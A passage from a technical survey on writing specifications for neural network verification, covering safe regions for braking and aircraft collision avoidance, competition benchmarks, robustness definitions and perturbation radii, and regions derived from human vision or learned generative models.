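If the system starts outside C and the network meets this specification for every action, the system never fails. At each decision, some action keeps the state outside C, and the specification requires the network to choose one. The same argument then applies at the next decision. The equations must also count failures that occur between decisions. This is a big advantage over the ACAS Xu properties, because a proof about single runs of the network guarantees safety for the whole flight, without a closed-loop analysis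 that tracks the network and the aircraft together.

When another aircraft or the weather can also affect the next state, the cautious rule in step 2 is to add a state if, whatever the controller does, some behaviour of the outside world leads into the set. This makes C larger, and it may then include states where failure is possible but unlikely.

### A braking example

Suppose a car is g metres from a stationary obstacle and approaching it at speed v. Every half second, the controller either brakes or lets the car keep going. Braking slows the car at 5 m/s², and failure means reaching the obstacle while still moving.

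A car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs v²/10 metres to stop. If the gap is smaller than that, a crash is unavoidable, so these states make up C. If the controller keeps going, the car covers another 0.5v metres before the next decision. Keeping going is therefore a mistake whenever the gap is smaller than

> 0.5v + v²/10

This required gap is 15 metres at 10 m/s, 30 metres at 15 m/s and 50 metres at 20 m/s. A requirement to brake whenever the gap is smaller can reasonably include the states in C, because braking there at least makes the impact less severe.

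The boundary is a curve because of the v² term. To turn the region into a polytope between 10 and 20 m/s, an engineer can draw a chord, the straight line through the two end points of the curve:

> chord: 3.5v − 20

The chord's largest error is at 15 m/s, where it gives 32.5 metres, 2.5 more than the car needs. The polytope contains the whole curved region plus a thin sliver above it. If a verifier proves that the network brakes everywhere in the polytope, the network also brakes everywhere it has to.

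This occasionally causes a false alarm. Suppose the network keeps the car at 15 m/s with a gap of 32 metres. Half a second later the gap is 24.5 metres and the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so the decision was safe, but the verifier still reports it as a counterexample.

The engineer could instead draw the tangent, the line that touches the curve at 15 m/s:

> tangent: 3.5v − 22.5

This tangent lies below the curve everywhere else, by as much as 2.5 metres at 10 and 20 m/s, so the polytope leaves out some unsafe states. For example, at 20 m/s the tangent gives 47.5 metres, so a car with a gap of 49 metres is outside the polytope and the specification allows the network to keep going. After half a second, the gap is 39 metres but the car needs 40 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s. The verifier's proof that the network meets the specification would be correct, but it would not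 rule out this crash.

Shorter chords reduce the false alarms quickly. With segments 5 m/s wide, the largest error is about 0.6 metres. With segments 1 m/s wide, it is 2.5 centimetres, but this takes ten queries instead of one. Chords are safe here because the unsafe region lies below the curve. If it lay above, a chord would leave out part of it, while a tangent would cover all of it and include some safe points.

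A more accurate linear approximation can't correct a wrong assumption about braking. If a wet road limits deceleration to 4 m/s², the required gap at 20 m/s is 60 metres instead of 50, an error four times as large as the worst one from the tangent.

### Calculated regions for vertical advisories

Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019) applied this reasoning to aircraft in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*. They built VerticalCAS, a simplified system that tells pilots to climb or descend rather than turn. It is loosely based on an early prototype of ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for commercial aircraft. VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each previous advisory. Each network takes as input the intruder's relative altitude, both aircraft's climb rates, and the time until the horizontal distance falls below 500 feet.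 It scores up to nine advisories, and the system issues the one with the highest score.

The derivation starts from the same 500-by-100-foot cylinder. Suppose both aircraft are flying level, the intruder will be within 500 feet horizontally in 10 seconds, and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravitational acceleration, reaches the target rate after about 3 seconds, and has gained about 211 feet when the intruder arrives. The cylinder's lower face is then 111 feet above the starting altitude, so any intruder below that level is safe. An intruder 400 feet above the starting altitude would also be safe if the pilot climbed at exactly 1,500 feet per minute, but the advisory allows a faster climb, so Julian and colleagues do not treat that position as safe.

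The networks do not receive the horizontal closing speed, so their inputs do not determine how long the intruder will stay within 500 feet. Julian and colleagues assume the worst case, in which it never leaves, and require the altitudes to remain safe from then on.

The system can change its advice a second later, so an advisory can be acceptable even in a state outside its safe region. Julian and colleagues therefore use "safeable" regions. An advisory is safeable if, after the aircraft has followed it for one second, the strongest available reversal or strengthening still prevents a near collision. An intruder 200 feet above is outside the safe region for the climb. But if the system orders a strong descent one second later, the aircraft will be about 170 feet below its starting altitude when the intruder arrives, which is low enough to avoid a near collision, so the climb is safeable.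 Julian and colleagues also exclude states in which no advisory is safeable, because no network output could meet the requirement there. For each advisory, the remaining unsafeable states correspond to B(a).

These regions are curved and not convex, so Reluplex could not use them directly. Julian and colleagues made three changes:

- They divided the aircraft's own climb rate, which runs from −100 to 100 feet per second, into 100 narrow ranges and used the worst case in each.
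- They replaced the curves with chords or tangents, whichever made the forbidden region larger.
- They cut the result into slices in time, each with one straight upper and one straight lower limit on altitude.

This gave 42,032 queries, which Reluplex answered in 11 hours. It found 3,957 counterexamples, or 9.4% of the queries (the paper prints 9.14%). In about two thirds of the counterexamples, the network advised "clear of conflict" although another advisory would still have been safeable.

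Some of these are serious faults. In one example, the intruder is seconds away and at nearly the same altitude, but the network's output indicates no conflict.

Other counterexamples come from a requirement that no network could meet. In some places, the regions where descending and climbing are forbidden meet at a single point, and no third advisory is safeable nearby. To pass, the network would have to switch between the two advisories at exactly that point. But a network only approximates the original table, so its switch is always slightly off, and the verifier finds a counterexample. Julian and colleagues call the requirement too strict and suggest checking only states where at least two advisories are safeable. They do not report how many of the 3,957 counterexamples are of this kind, so the total is a poor measure of how dangerous the networks are.

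The total number of counterexamples also depends on the slicing, because each query returns at most one. The network used after "clear of conflict" produced 456 in the main run and 1,476 in a second experiment with different slices.

That second experiment tested how much the choice of lines matters. Julian and colleagues used segments between 0.125 and 2 seconds long, first over-covering the forbidden region and then under-covering it. They found 1,476 counterexamples every time. The straight lines therefore did not cause the failures, probably because most counterexamples lie where the boundary is straight anyway, after the aircraft has reached its target climb rate. Under-covering is still not acceptable in general, because the choice between over-covering and under-covering matters when the verifier finds no counterexamples and someone wants to rely on the proof.

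The guarantee assumes that the pilot responds at once, and Julian and colleagues leave pilot delay to future work. The equation for the climb also has no term for an intruder that changes its climb rate halfway through. These omissions matter, since a half-second delay in the braking example added 10 metres to the required gap at 20 m/s.

### Appending a checking function to the network

Instead of straightening the region, an engineer can build the curve into the network. For the car, this means adding a few operations that calculate one extra output:

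> s = 0.5v + v²/10 − g

A positive s means the gap is too small. The input region can now be a plain box, such as speeds from 10 to 20 m/s and gaps from 0 to 100 metres. The unsafe region is the set of outputs where s is at least zero and the network selects the action of keeping going. This set is an intersection of half-spaces. The specification matches the formula exactly, with no need to approximate a curve by a chord or tangent.

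The verifier still has to handle the curve, because v² is now computed inside the network. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, encloses functions such as sines and squares between straight lines, and divides the problem into smaller parts where the lines are too loose. An engineer who draws the chord and tangent by hand can pick the wrong line, whereas this software is designed to err on the safe side. However, fewer tools can verify such a network. Bright, another entrant described by Ladner and colleagues, supports only networks built with ReLUs.

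The competition's power-grid benchmark shows the method on a realistic scale. A network predicts how to run the generators on a grid for a given demand. A second part, appended to it, calculates how far the prediction violates four kinds of constraint:

- the power entering and leaving each junction must balance
- no transmission line may carry more than its limit
- each generator must stay within its range
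- so must each voltage

The first constraint is a law of physics and the rest are operating limits of the equipment. Together they involve sines, cosines and squares, but the specification only requires each violation to stay below a threshold.

That threshold has less basis in physics than the equations do. A network that predicts approximate solutions has difficulty satisfying the equations exactly, so the designers allow a tolerance. They tested whether a simple search could easily find a counterexample, and chose a tolerance and a range of demand for which it could not. This makes the problem suitably difficult for a competition, but a grid operator would want a tolerance based on what the lines and transformers can withstand.

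Sometimes the appended part is needed only because of the file format. LinearizeNN concerns a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. Its designers had approximated the controller by a set of linear models, which are much easier to combine with equations of motion, and wanted to prove that the network's output always stays within a fixed margin of the model's. For an input x, the requirement is

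> Ax + b + lower margin ≤ f(x) ≤ Ax + b + upper margin

Everything here except the network is linear. VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express limits that depend on the input, so a connection carries the input through to the output. A linear layer then computes the difference, which only has to stay between two constants. VNN-LIB 2.0 supports this arithmetic as well as nonlinear operations. The 2026 competition included a nonlinear adaptive cruise control benchmark, with 50 problems, that exists only in version 2.0.

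Engineers can also append the equations of motion to the network. In a benchmark called cersyve, each network contains a controller, the dynamics of the system it controls and a function that marks states as safe. Two output inequalities express that the marked states satisfy the safety constraints and that the system never leaves the marked states. The input region is the whole bounded state space, whereas some ACAS Xu properties cover only a few parts per billion of theirs. But the function that marks safe states is learned. In another benchmark, about a small quadrotor, the dynamics are learned too. Its designers trained a ReLU network to imitate them so that verifiers would not have to handle sines or cosines. A proof then applies to the imitation, and someone still has to bound how far the real quadrotor departs from it.

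### When physics offers no definition of failure

Somebody has to supply the failure set before any of these calculations can start. The car's was obvious, but in aviation people took decades to agree on a cylinder and had to choose an acceptable risk before they could put numbers on "well clear". In both cases, people could at least state the failure in distances and speeds, which the network receives as inputs or engineers can calculate from them.

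Physics can define an input region only if the network's inputs can be related to physical quantities. Equations of motion can determine how close a car may come to a pedestrian, but a network that looks for pedestrians receives the brightness of thousands of pixels, and those equations don't specify which combinations of brightness show a person. For such networks, the only firm starting points are individual pictures that people have already labelled.

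## Regions drawn around known examples in image recognition

Experts cannot write down the region of images that show a pedestrian. Even a colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 high has 3,072 brightness values, and the inequalities would have to pick out the lists of values that show a pedestrian. A dark coat against snow and a white coat at night give nearly opposite values at the same pixels. People can recognise a pedestrian in both a photograph and its negative, but the point halfway between the two is a uniform grey image. Because polytopes are convex, any polytope that contains both pictures also contains the grey one.

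Engineers use machine learning for vision precisely because they cannot state clear requirements for it, as Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the difficulty in terms of the data manifold, the set of inputs a network will receive in operation. A specification needs to cover only these inputs, since there is no reason to require a particular answer for random static. But the data manifold usually has no precise mathematical definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the images they already have.

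### Local robustness

Take an image x̂ whose label is beyond dispute, and choose a radius ε. Image classifiers usually pick the class with the highest score, so the requirement is:

> for every x with |xᵢ − x̂ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the correct class has the highest score

With ten classes, the unsafe region is a union of nine half-spaces, one for each rival class.

This specification is attractive because it needs only one labeled picture and the widely accepted assumption that a small enough change cannot turn a pedestrian, for example, into something else. Nobody has to define what a pedestrian looks like. The same method works for any classifier, so researchers can use it to compare networks and verifiers. Counterexamples are also easy to judge, because people can look at the two pictures and see the same object in both.

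Checking local robustness also exposes a weakness that ordinary testing misses. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) trained small networks to classify pictures of clothing and German traffic signs. With ordinary training, slightly larger versions got 88% and 92% of the test images right. The verifier Marabou could prove a stable label, at a radius of 0.1, for only 1.5% of the clothing images and 0.5% of the signs. Yet in the two random-sampling tests reported, at least 98% of the points met the robustness requirement.

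A calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels in a clothing image, with weights of equal size. If every pixel changes by ε in whichever direction worsens the score, the effects add up. If every pixel changes by a random amount up to ε, most of the effects cancel. The coordinated change therefore moves the score about 48 times as far as a typical random one. Random testing almost never finds the coordinated change, but a verifier must account for it.

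### Four definitions of robustness

Casadio and colleagues compare four requirements that researchers have called robustness. Each applies to every image x within ε of the known image.

| Definition | Requirement | Numbers to choose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classification robustness | The correct class has the highest score | ε |
| Strong classification robustness | The correct class has a probability above η, for example 0.52 | ε, η |
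| Standard robustness | The output differs from the output for the known image by at most δ | ε, δ |
| Lipschitz robustness | The output differs by at most L times the distance between the two images | ε, L |

The same network can meet one robustness requirement and fail another. Casadio and colleagues trained a traffic-sign network with the Lipschitz requirement and checked the regions around 200 test images. The network met standard robustness for 97% of the images, classification robustness for 4.5%, and Lipschitz robustness for none.

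The gap between 97% and 4.5% probably comes from the choice of δ. Casadio and colleagues set it to 10, so the top class can lose a lead of less than 20 points while every score stays within the limit. Standard robustness also compares the network's outputs only with its own output for the known example, so a network that misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign throughout the region can satisfy it.

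Classification robustness has a different problem with ambiguous images. Suppose a network gives a scrawled digit a 51% probability of being a 7, and a small change to the image lowers this to 49%, so the network now classifies it as a 9. This violates classification robustness, although the output has barely changed and the digit is unclear. If a small change instead raises the probability from 51% to 91%, the label stays the same, so classification robustness is satisfied. Standard robustness with a suitable δ is more sensible here, because it allows the first change and rules out the second.

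The requirements can even contradict each other if two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, because their regions overlap and no network can give both labels in the overlap. Casadio and colleagues therefore advise against both classification versions where possible. They consider Lipschitz robustness the most desirable of the four but also the hardest to interpret, because few people could say what it means for scores to change by at most twice the distance between two pictures.

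The verification competition mostly uses classification robustness. This is defensible for datasets of clear pictures, and it requires choosing only one number, the size of the region around each example. Anyone who calls a network "robust" still needs to say which definition they mean.

### What the region leaves out

Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 allows each value to move by up to two steps. Hardly anyone would notice if the whole picture were brightened by three steps, but this moves every pixel by 3/255, which puts the picture outside the region. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel can take it much further out, because pixels along the edge of a dark object may turn from black to white.

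The region contains about 10²¹⁴⁷ pictures, because each of the 3,072 values has five possible settings. Nearly all of them show the original covered in faint static, with a pattern that no ordinary change of light or position would produce.

The region is a box because distance is measured as the largest change in any coordinate. This measure works well for modelling an attacker who can alter pixels at will, but poorly for modelling weather, lighting and movement, which change many pixels together by large amounts.

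Boetius and Leue (2023), in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties*, object that local specifications guarantee nothing about inputs that are not close to known ones, and that a network in use is very likely to receive such inputs. For example, two photographs taken a moment apart from a moving car will differ by more than two steps at some pixel, so a new photograph will almost certainly lie outside every checked region.

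Boetius and Leue propose specifications that cover the whole input space. The obvious version requires any two images within ε of each other to get the same label, but this is far too strong. A series of small steps leads from any image to any other, so the network would have to give every image the same label. They describe two ways out:

- The scores for two nearby images may differ, but only by a fixed amount.
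- The network gets an extra output that means "not robust here", and two nearby images may get different labels only if the network flags at least one of them.

A verifier checks such a requirement by analysing two copies of the network together. The requirement no longer depends on known examples, but it also no longer uses their labels. A network that returns the same scores for every image satisfies the first version, and one that flags every image satisfies the second. Checking whether the network recognises pedestrians still requires a separate test.

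### Who chose the radius

Ladner and colleagues describe the specifications of 23 of the 30 benchmarks in the 2026 competition. The table sorts these benchmarks by where their specifications came from.

| Origin | Benchmarks | Problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A perturbation radius around a known image | 9: ViT, VGGNet16, traffic signs, CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, YOLO, CORA, certified training, MetaRoom | 1,075 |
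| Physics or operating limits | 3: ml4acopf (power grids), cersyve, LSNC-ReLU | 161 |
| Rules written by engineers | 3: ACAS Xu, Collins bearing life, NN4Sys (computer systems) | 442 |
| A learned model | 4: cGAN, distribution shift, LinearizeNN, safeNLP | 1,233 |
| Random numbers or artificial puzzles | 3: TLLVerifyBench, SAT ReLU, SoundnessBench | 192 |
| Older benchmarks, some with networks rewritten to be harder to verify | 1: Relusplitter | 120 |

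Some benchmarks could go in more than one row. The bearing networks also have robustness properties with a radius, and the two control benchmarks in the physics row rely on learned components. The safeNLP benchmark, which is about sentences, accounts for 1,080 of the 1,233 problems in the row for learned models.

More benchmarks get their input regions from a perturbation radius than from any other source. None of the nine descriptions bases its radius on camera noise, the weather or what people can see. The traffic-sign benchmark uses radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 around three randomly chosen images per network, with no reason given for these values. The ViT benchmark uses a radius of 1/255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. The certified-training benchmark tests each network at the radius it was trained for.

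The three benchmarks in the row for random numbers and puzzles are openly artificial. In TLLVerifyBench, the verifier must determine whether the network's output can fall on a randomly chosen side of a random number. SAT ReLU encodes logic puzzles with known answers. These specifications mean nothing for safety, but they don't need to, because the benchmarks are meant to test the verifiers.

Several image benchmarks also select problems by difficulty. ViT excludes every image for which a strong attack found a counterexample or a basic verifier could easily prove the property. CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet exclude images for which a basic verifier could prove the property, but keep a small proportion with known counterexamples (around 18% for CIFAR100). The certified-training benchmark selects images by how long a leading verifier took on each of 10,000 test images per network. It includes two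 that finished within 10 seconds, two that took up to 100 seconds, three that took up to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out.

These ways of filtering problems are sensible for a competition, because problems that every entrant can solve do not help rank the entrants. But the share of the selected problems that a verifier proves is not an estimate of the network's robustness, because it depends mostly on how the problems were filtered.

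### How far the verdict depends on the radius

The certified-training benchmark reports results from before the selection. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The networks below classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

| Radius | Network | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
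| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Increasing the radius from two brightness steps to eight roughly halves the certified accuracy, although eight steps are still only 3% of the brightness range. Each network was trained for its own radius, so certified accuracy drops both because the requirement is harder to satisfy over a larger region and because training for that region lowers accuracy. The 8/255 networks misclassify more than 40% of unchanged images. Even among the images that the standard-width networks classify correctly, the certified share falls from 79% to 62%.

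The timeouts also matter at the smaller radius. If all the unresolved images were robust, the wide network's certified accuracy would rise to 74.61% and the standard network's to 72.62%. The table therefore does not show which network is more robust, even though their certified accuracies differ by almost six points.

Certified accuracy can also be used to estimate performance on new images. If the test images are a fair sample of what the network will receive, about 66% of new images should be classified correctly and keep their label under changes of up to 2/255. This is a statistical estimate based on proofs about individual test images. It would not carry over to images from a different camera or images taken in fog.

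In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues varied the radius of the region around each image while keeping the network and images fixed. Boeing had trained the network to label objects as a person, a vehicle or something novel. The verifier had two hours for each of 20 images that the network classified correctly.

| Radius | Proved robust | Counterexample found | Timeout |
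| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Depending on the radius, the verifier proved the same network robust on every image or on none. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, so the regions at the two smaller radii contain only one image that such a file can store, the original. The 20 proofs at the smallest radius took about 42 minutes each. At a radius of 0.01, about two and a half steps, one counterexample made the network report a vehicle as a novel object.

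A radius can also be too large. Kouvaros and colleagues checked a second Boeing network, which predicts from positions, headings and speeds whether a landing aircraft will collide with a vehicle on the ground. They used regions centred on 50 situations that ended in a collision, and the number of robust predictions fell from 48 at a radius of 0.05 to 45 at 1.5. The researchers suspect that the wider regions include situations where the aircraft and vehicle would miss each other, in which case the specification wrongly requires the network to predict a collision.

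### Measuring the change in physical units

Many researchers who accept these criticisms keep the known image but replace the pixel radius with semantic perturbations, which are meaningful changes such as shifts in brightness, contrast or camera position. Kouvaros and colleagues see richer specifications for perception as an important direction for the field.

Brightness shows how this works. Let b be the amount added to every pixel:

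> x = x̂ + b, with b between −20/255 and 20/255

An engineer adds this formula as an extra layer in front of the network, much as the power-grid designers added a checking function behind theirs. The enlarged network has a single input, b, and the input region is an interval. This region covers the picture brightened by three steps or by 20, but none of the static. A few extra ReLUs keep the pixels between black and white. The verifier searches one dimension instead of 3,072, and a camera engineer can discuss whether 20 steps is a suitable limit.

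The proof covers only this one change. A picture that is brighter and slightly blurred is outside the region, so somebody has to list the changes that matter and decide which can occur together.

Camera movement is harder because no such simple formula describes its effect on the pixels. MetaRoom, a benchmark for indoor robots, uses a dense three-dimensional scan of a room to calculate the picture the camera would take from each position. The network has to give the object the same label, one of 20 possible labels, while the camera moves along one axis or turns about another.

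The competition version simplifies this into a box, in which each pixel can take any value between its lowest and highest during the movement. The box includes every picture along the path, so a proof for the box also holds for the movement. It also includes pictures that combine one pixel from the start of the path with another from the end, which no camera position could produce, and these extra pictures make the requirement harder to prove.

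The movements are tiny. Ladner and colleagues give 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees as examples. The first is a hundredth of a millimetre in each direction, and a robot travelling at one metre per second would cross the whole range in 20 microseconds. The second would shift the view of a point ten metres away by about 0.04 millimetres. The limits are probably this small because once an edge in the scene crosses a pixel, the pixel's range widens to the full contrast between the two surfaces, and the box grows quickly. Physical units make it obvious how little the proof covers, while a limit of 1/255 can seem substantial to someone who does not know the scale.

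### Requirements for object detection

A car also has to locate pedestrians, so a single label for the whole image is not enough. The competition's YOLO benchmark is a simplified version of this task. The network divides an image of 52 by 52 pixels into a grid of 13 by 13 cells and proposes five bounding boxes for each cell, 845 in total. Each box has a position, a class and a confidence score.

For every permitted change to the image, at least one box must still predict the same object with confidence above a set threshold. A counterexample must therefore make all 845 boxes fail on the same image. This requirement is closer to "do not miss the pedestrian" than a requirement that the image's label stay the same, and it sensibly allows any box to make the detection.

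As described, though, the property doesn't limit how far the box may be from the object, or how many extra boxes may appear where there is no object. A braking system would need both limits. The input region is still defined by a radius around a known picture, so even with the better output requirement, the property doesn't cover the picture brightened by three steps.

### Thresholds measured from human vision

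Hu and colleagues give the most direct answer to who should choose the radius. They require that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either, so the size of the region can be measured.

They first needed a scale that works for different kinds of change, since a blur setting and a brightness setting are not comparable. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how good a changed picture looks next to the original, where 1 means no loss. The visual change is:

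> Δ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture, and Δ = 1 − VIF otherwise

Hu and colleagues based the changes on a checklist of hazards in computer vision. They kept 954 of its 1,470 entries and chose eight transformations that match hazards on the list and vary continuously. About 2,000 people recruited online then saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture. The experiment produced 80,000 answers, half of them about unchanged originals, for the more detailed of two image collections.

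The threshold for each transformation is the amount of visual change at which people's accuracy drops by a statistically significant amount.

| Change | Detailed photographs (ImageNet) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not measured |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not measured |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
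| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | not measured |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | not measured |

Most of these thresholds allow far more than an imperceptible change. People could still spot a car after blur had removed nearly all of the picture's measured quality. The lower thresholds for the small photographs, which already look blurry, show that a threshold applies only to one task and one kind of image, so a carmaker that changes its camera would have to measure its thresholds again.

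Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close. The accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used classifier, fell from 99.53% to 99.08% with Gaussian noise inside the human range. The largest drop was eight percentage points, for a classifier of the small photographs when contrast changed. The requirement allows no drop at all, so engineers learn much more from the size of the drop than from a "fail" alone.

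These results come from sampling, and the requirement is about averages, which makes it hard to give to a verifier that needs the correct answer at every point of the region. People also make mistakes below the threshold, so the region contains some pictures in which a person would miss the car. The threshold also depends on the size of the experiment, because a larger one can detect a smaller drop. An engineer could convert the threshold into a range of blur or brightness settings for each image and have a verifier check that range, but would first have to remove the settings that make that image unreadable.

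Human vision may also not remain a demanding standard. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) found a larger gap between people and networks than earlier tests had, especially for blur. But *LAION-C* (2025) reported that the best models matched or slightly surpassed people on heavily distorted pictures, and that models were usually more accurate than people when something covered part of the image or the lighting changed. For those distortions, a requirement based on human limits may now set a lower standard than a good network can meet. Both results are weak evidence about worst cases because they measure accuracy on samples, and the clothing and traffic-sign networks also did well on random samples.

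Ready-made software can apply all eight of Hu and colleagues' transformations to any picture. No comparable formula describes how a picture changes when a pedestrian turns sideways or opens an umbrella, so some researchers train a second network to generate such variations.

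## Regions learned from data

People can recognise a stop sign in a picture, but they cannot describe every stop sign in pixels. Researchers who favour learned specifications therefore have people label examples, then fit a model to the labels and use it to set the region's boundary.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, propose including a network trained to detect stop signs in the specification for "slow down at a stop sign". The requirement then applies to the images in which that network detects a stop sign.

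Small regions around known images contain almost no new ones. Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) show this in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* with handwritten digits, whose pixels run from 0 to 1. For one test image of a 1, the closest training image differs by 0.53 at some pixel. But changing the pixels of that training image by at most 0.2 can make the network classify it as an 8. Any box around the training image that is large enough to include the test image therefore also includes the misclassified one.

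In most of this work, people still write the unsafe outputs by hand as a few linear inequalities, and only the input region is learned.

### A classifier for the input condition

Audi developed a network that looks at a camera image and returns the next point a car should drive to and the direction it should face. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, wanted to prove that it never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. "Far to the left" is a simple limit on the output. To express "the road bends to the right", they trained a small classifier on labelled images. Its inputs are the values of neurons in one of the Audi network's last layers. The verifier's question becomes:

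Is there a vector of neuron values for which the classifier reports a right bend and the rest of the network suggests steering far left?

Every image produces some vector of neuron values at a given layer. If no vector breaks the requirement, no image that the classifier recognises can break it. The verifier can therefore skip the earlier layers, which makes verifying a very large network manageable.

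Allowing every possible combination of neuron values would include some that no road scene produces, so Cheng and colleagues built a polytope from the values their training images produced. They recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron. These bounds alone form a box, which was often too loose, so they also recorded the range of differences between neighbouring neurons. The images came from one stretch of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes. A new image might produce values outside the polytope, so the proof comes with a monitor that checks the neuron values while the car drives and warns if they leave it.

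The proof about steering far left succeeded, but it holds only if the classifier is right and the monitor raises no alarm. The researchers could not prove that the network never suggests driving straight on at a right bend, and they suspect that the network itself is at fault. For other conditions, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance, probably because the last layers keep only the information the network needs for its output. If a network wrongly ignores traffic in the next lane, its last layers may contain no information about that traffic, in which case engineers cannot use those layers to state the requirement that the network violates.

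A false alarm from the classifier adds images to the region, which makes the proof harder than necessary. If the classifier misses the condition, the region leaves out images that the requirement should cover, and the verifier's output does not show the omission. Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image shows the condition and the classifier misses it. They offer a guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided the network behaves safely on any training images that the classifier missed.

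This probability is easy to misread because it counts all images. Suppose 2% of images show a right bend and the classifier misses a quarter of them. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, although the proof doesn't cover a quarter of right bends. A classifier that never reports a bend would still get a 98% guarantee, even though nothing would be proved. The share of bends that the classifier misses is much more useful.

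### Networks as conditions in a formula

Xie and colleagues avoid the problem of lost information by training a separate network g on the images themselves. If f is the network that controls the car, the requirement is:

> if g(x) = "yes, a stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate"

A verifier can treat two networks with a shared input as one larger network, so the researchers only had to make small changes to the existing verifier Marabou. However, the verifier has to analyse both networks in full, starting from the pixels.

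Their 2,200 test problems used handwritten digits and ten types of German traffic sign, with the signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. No hidden layer had more than 35 neurons. One requirement was that, for every possible image, if g recognises a given class, f must output that class. The verifier proved this for all the traffic-sign networks. For the digits, it found a counterexample in every case except one, which timed out.

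Xie and colleagues think the low resolution of the signs explains why the proofs succeeded. But a detector that never outputs "yes" would satisfy the same formula for any f, so such a proof should be reported with the number of real signs the detector finds.

Errors that the two networks share are harder to notice. If snow on a stop sign hides it from both g and f, the "if" part of the formula is false, so the requirement holds even though the car doesn't stop. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training g on different data from f, and preferably with a different design. They also suggest that regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply reference detectors. A detector from outside the company would be easier to trust, but it might also miss snow-covered signs, which are probably rare in everyone's data.

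The same method can restrict a proof to realistic images. An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, and it usually does badly on images unlike its training data. Adding the condition "the autoencoder reconstructs x to within ε" therefore excludes most random noise. Before the researchers added this condition, the counterexamples for digits were often noise, and they could not find one that resembled the dataset. The two examples they show with the condition look like digits, which makes them more useful for finding what is wrong with the network.

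### Models that generate the camera images

The input region can be the set of all images that a generative model can produce. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. (Guy Katz, who led the work on the ACAS Xu properties, is a different researcher.) A camera on the wing of a Cessna supplies an image, which software reduces to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A network uses these pixels to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, and a simple rule turns the two estimates into a steering angle.

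The requirement "stay on the runway" is easy to write in terms of position and heading, but the controller receives 128 brightness values. To connect them, the researchers trained a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN, on 10,000 images from a flight simulator. Its generator produces an image for a given position and heading, while its discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from simulator images. Training them against each other makes the generated images more realistic. The generator also takes two latent variables, numbers between −1 and 1 that account for details that position and heading don't determine, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view.

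Connecting the generator to the controller gives a single network with four inputs instead of 128, and the input region becomes a box. Katz and colleagues divided the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and used a verifier to bound the steering angle in each. They then used the equations of motion to find which cells the aircraft could reach next. The aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, as long as the heading error is reasonably small. If it starts on the runway with its heading at most 10 degrees off, it reaches a small area near the centre line within 16 seconds and remains there.

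The guarantees cover only images the generator can produce, and it was trained on images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The researchers leave other weather and times of day to future work. To measure how well the generator covers even its training data, they used a verifier to find the closest image it could produce to each training image. This showed that a version they rejected could produce only images of the runway between the dashes. In the worst match for the version they used, an edge line was at a slightly wrong angle.

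The researchers also narrowed the input region after finding in the first verification runs that the generator often drew flawed images when the latent variables were close to their limits. They cut the range to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36% of the possible combinations. The match to the training images hardly suffered, which supports the decision, but a less careful team could remove inconvenient failures in the same way.

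In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) replace the set of all images showing a car 5 metres ahead with the set of all images that one particular cGAN can produce for that distance. They state that safety on the generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world.

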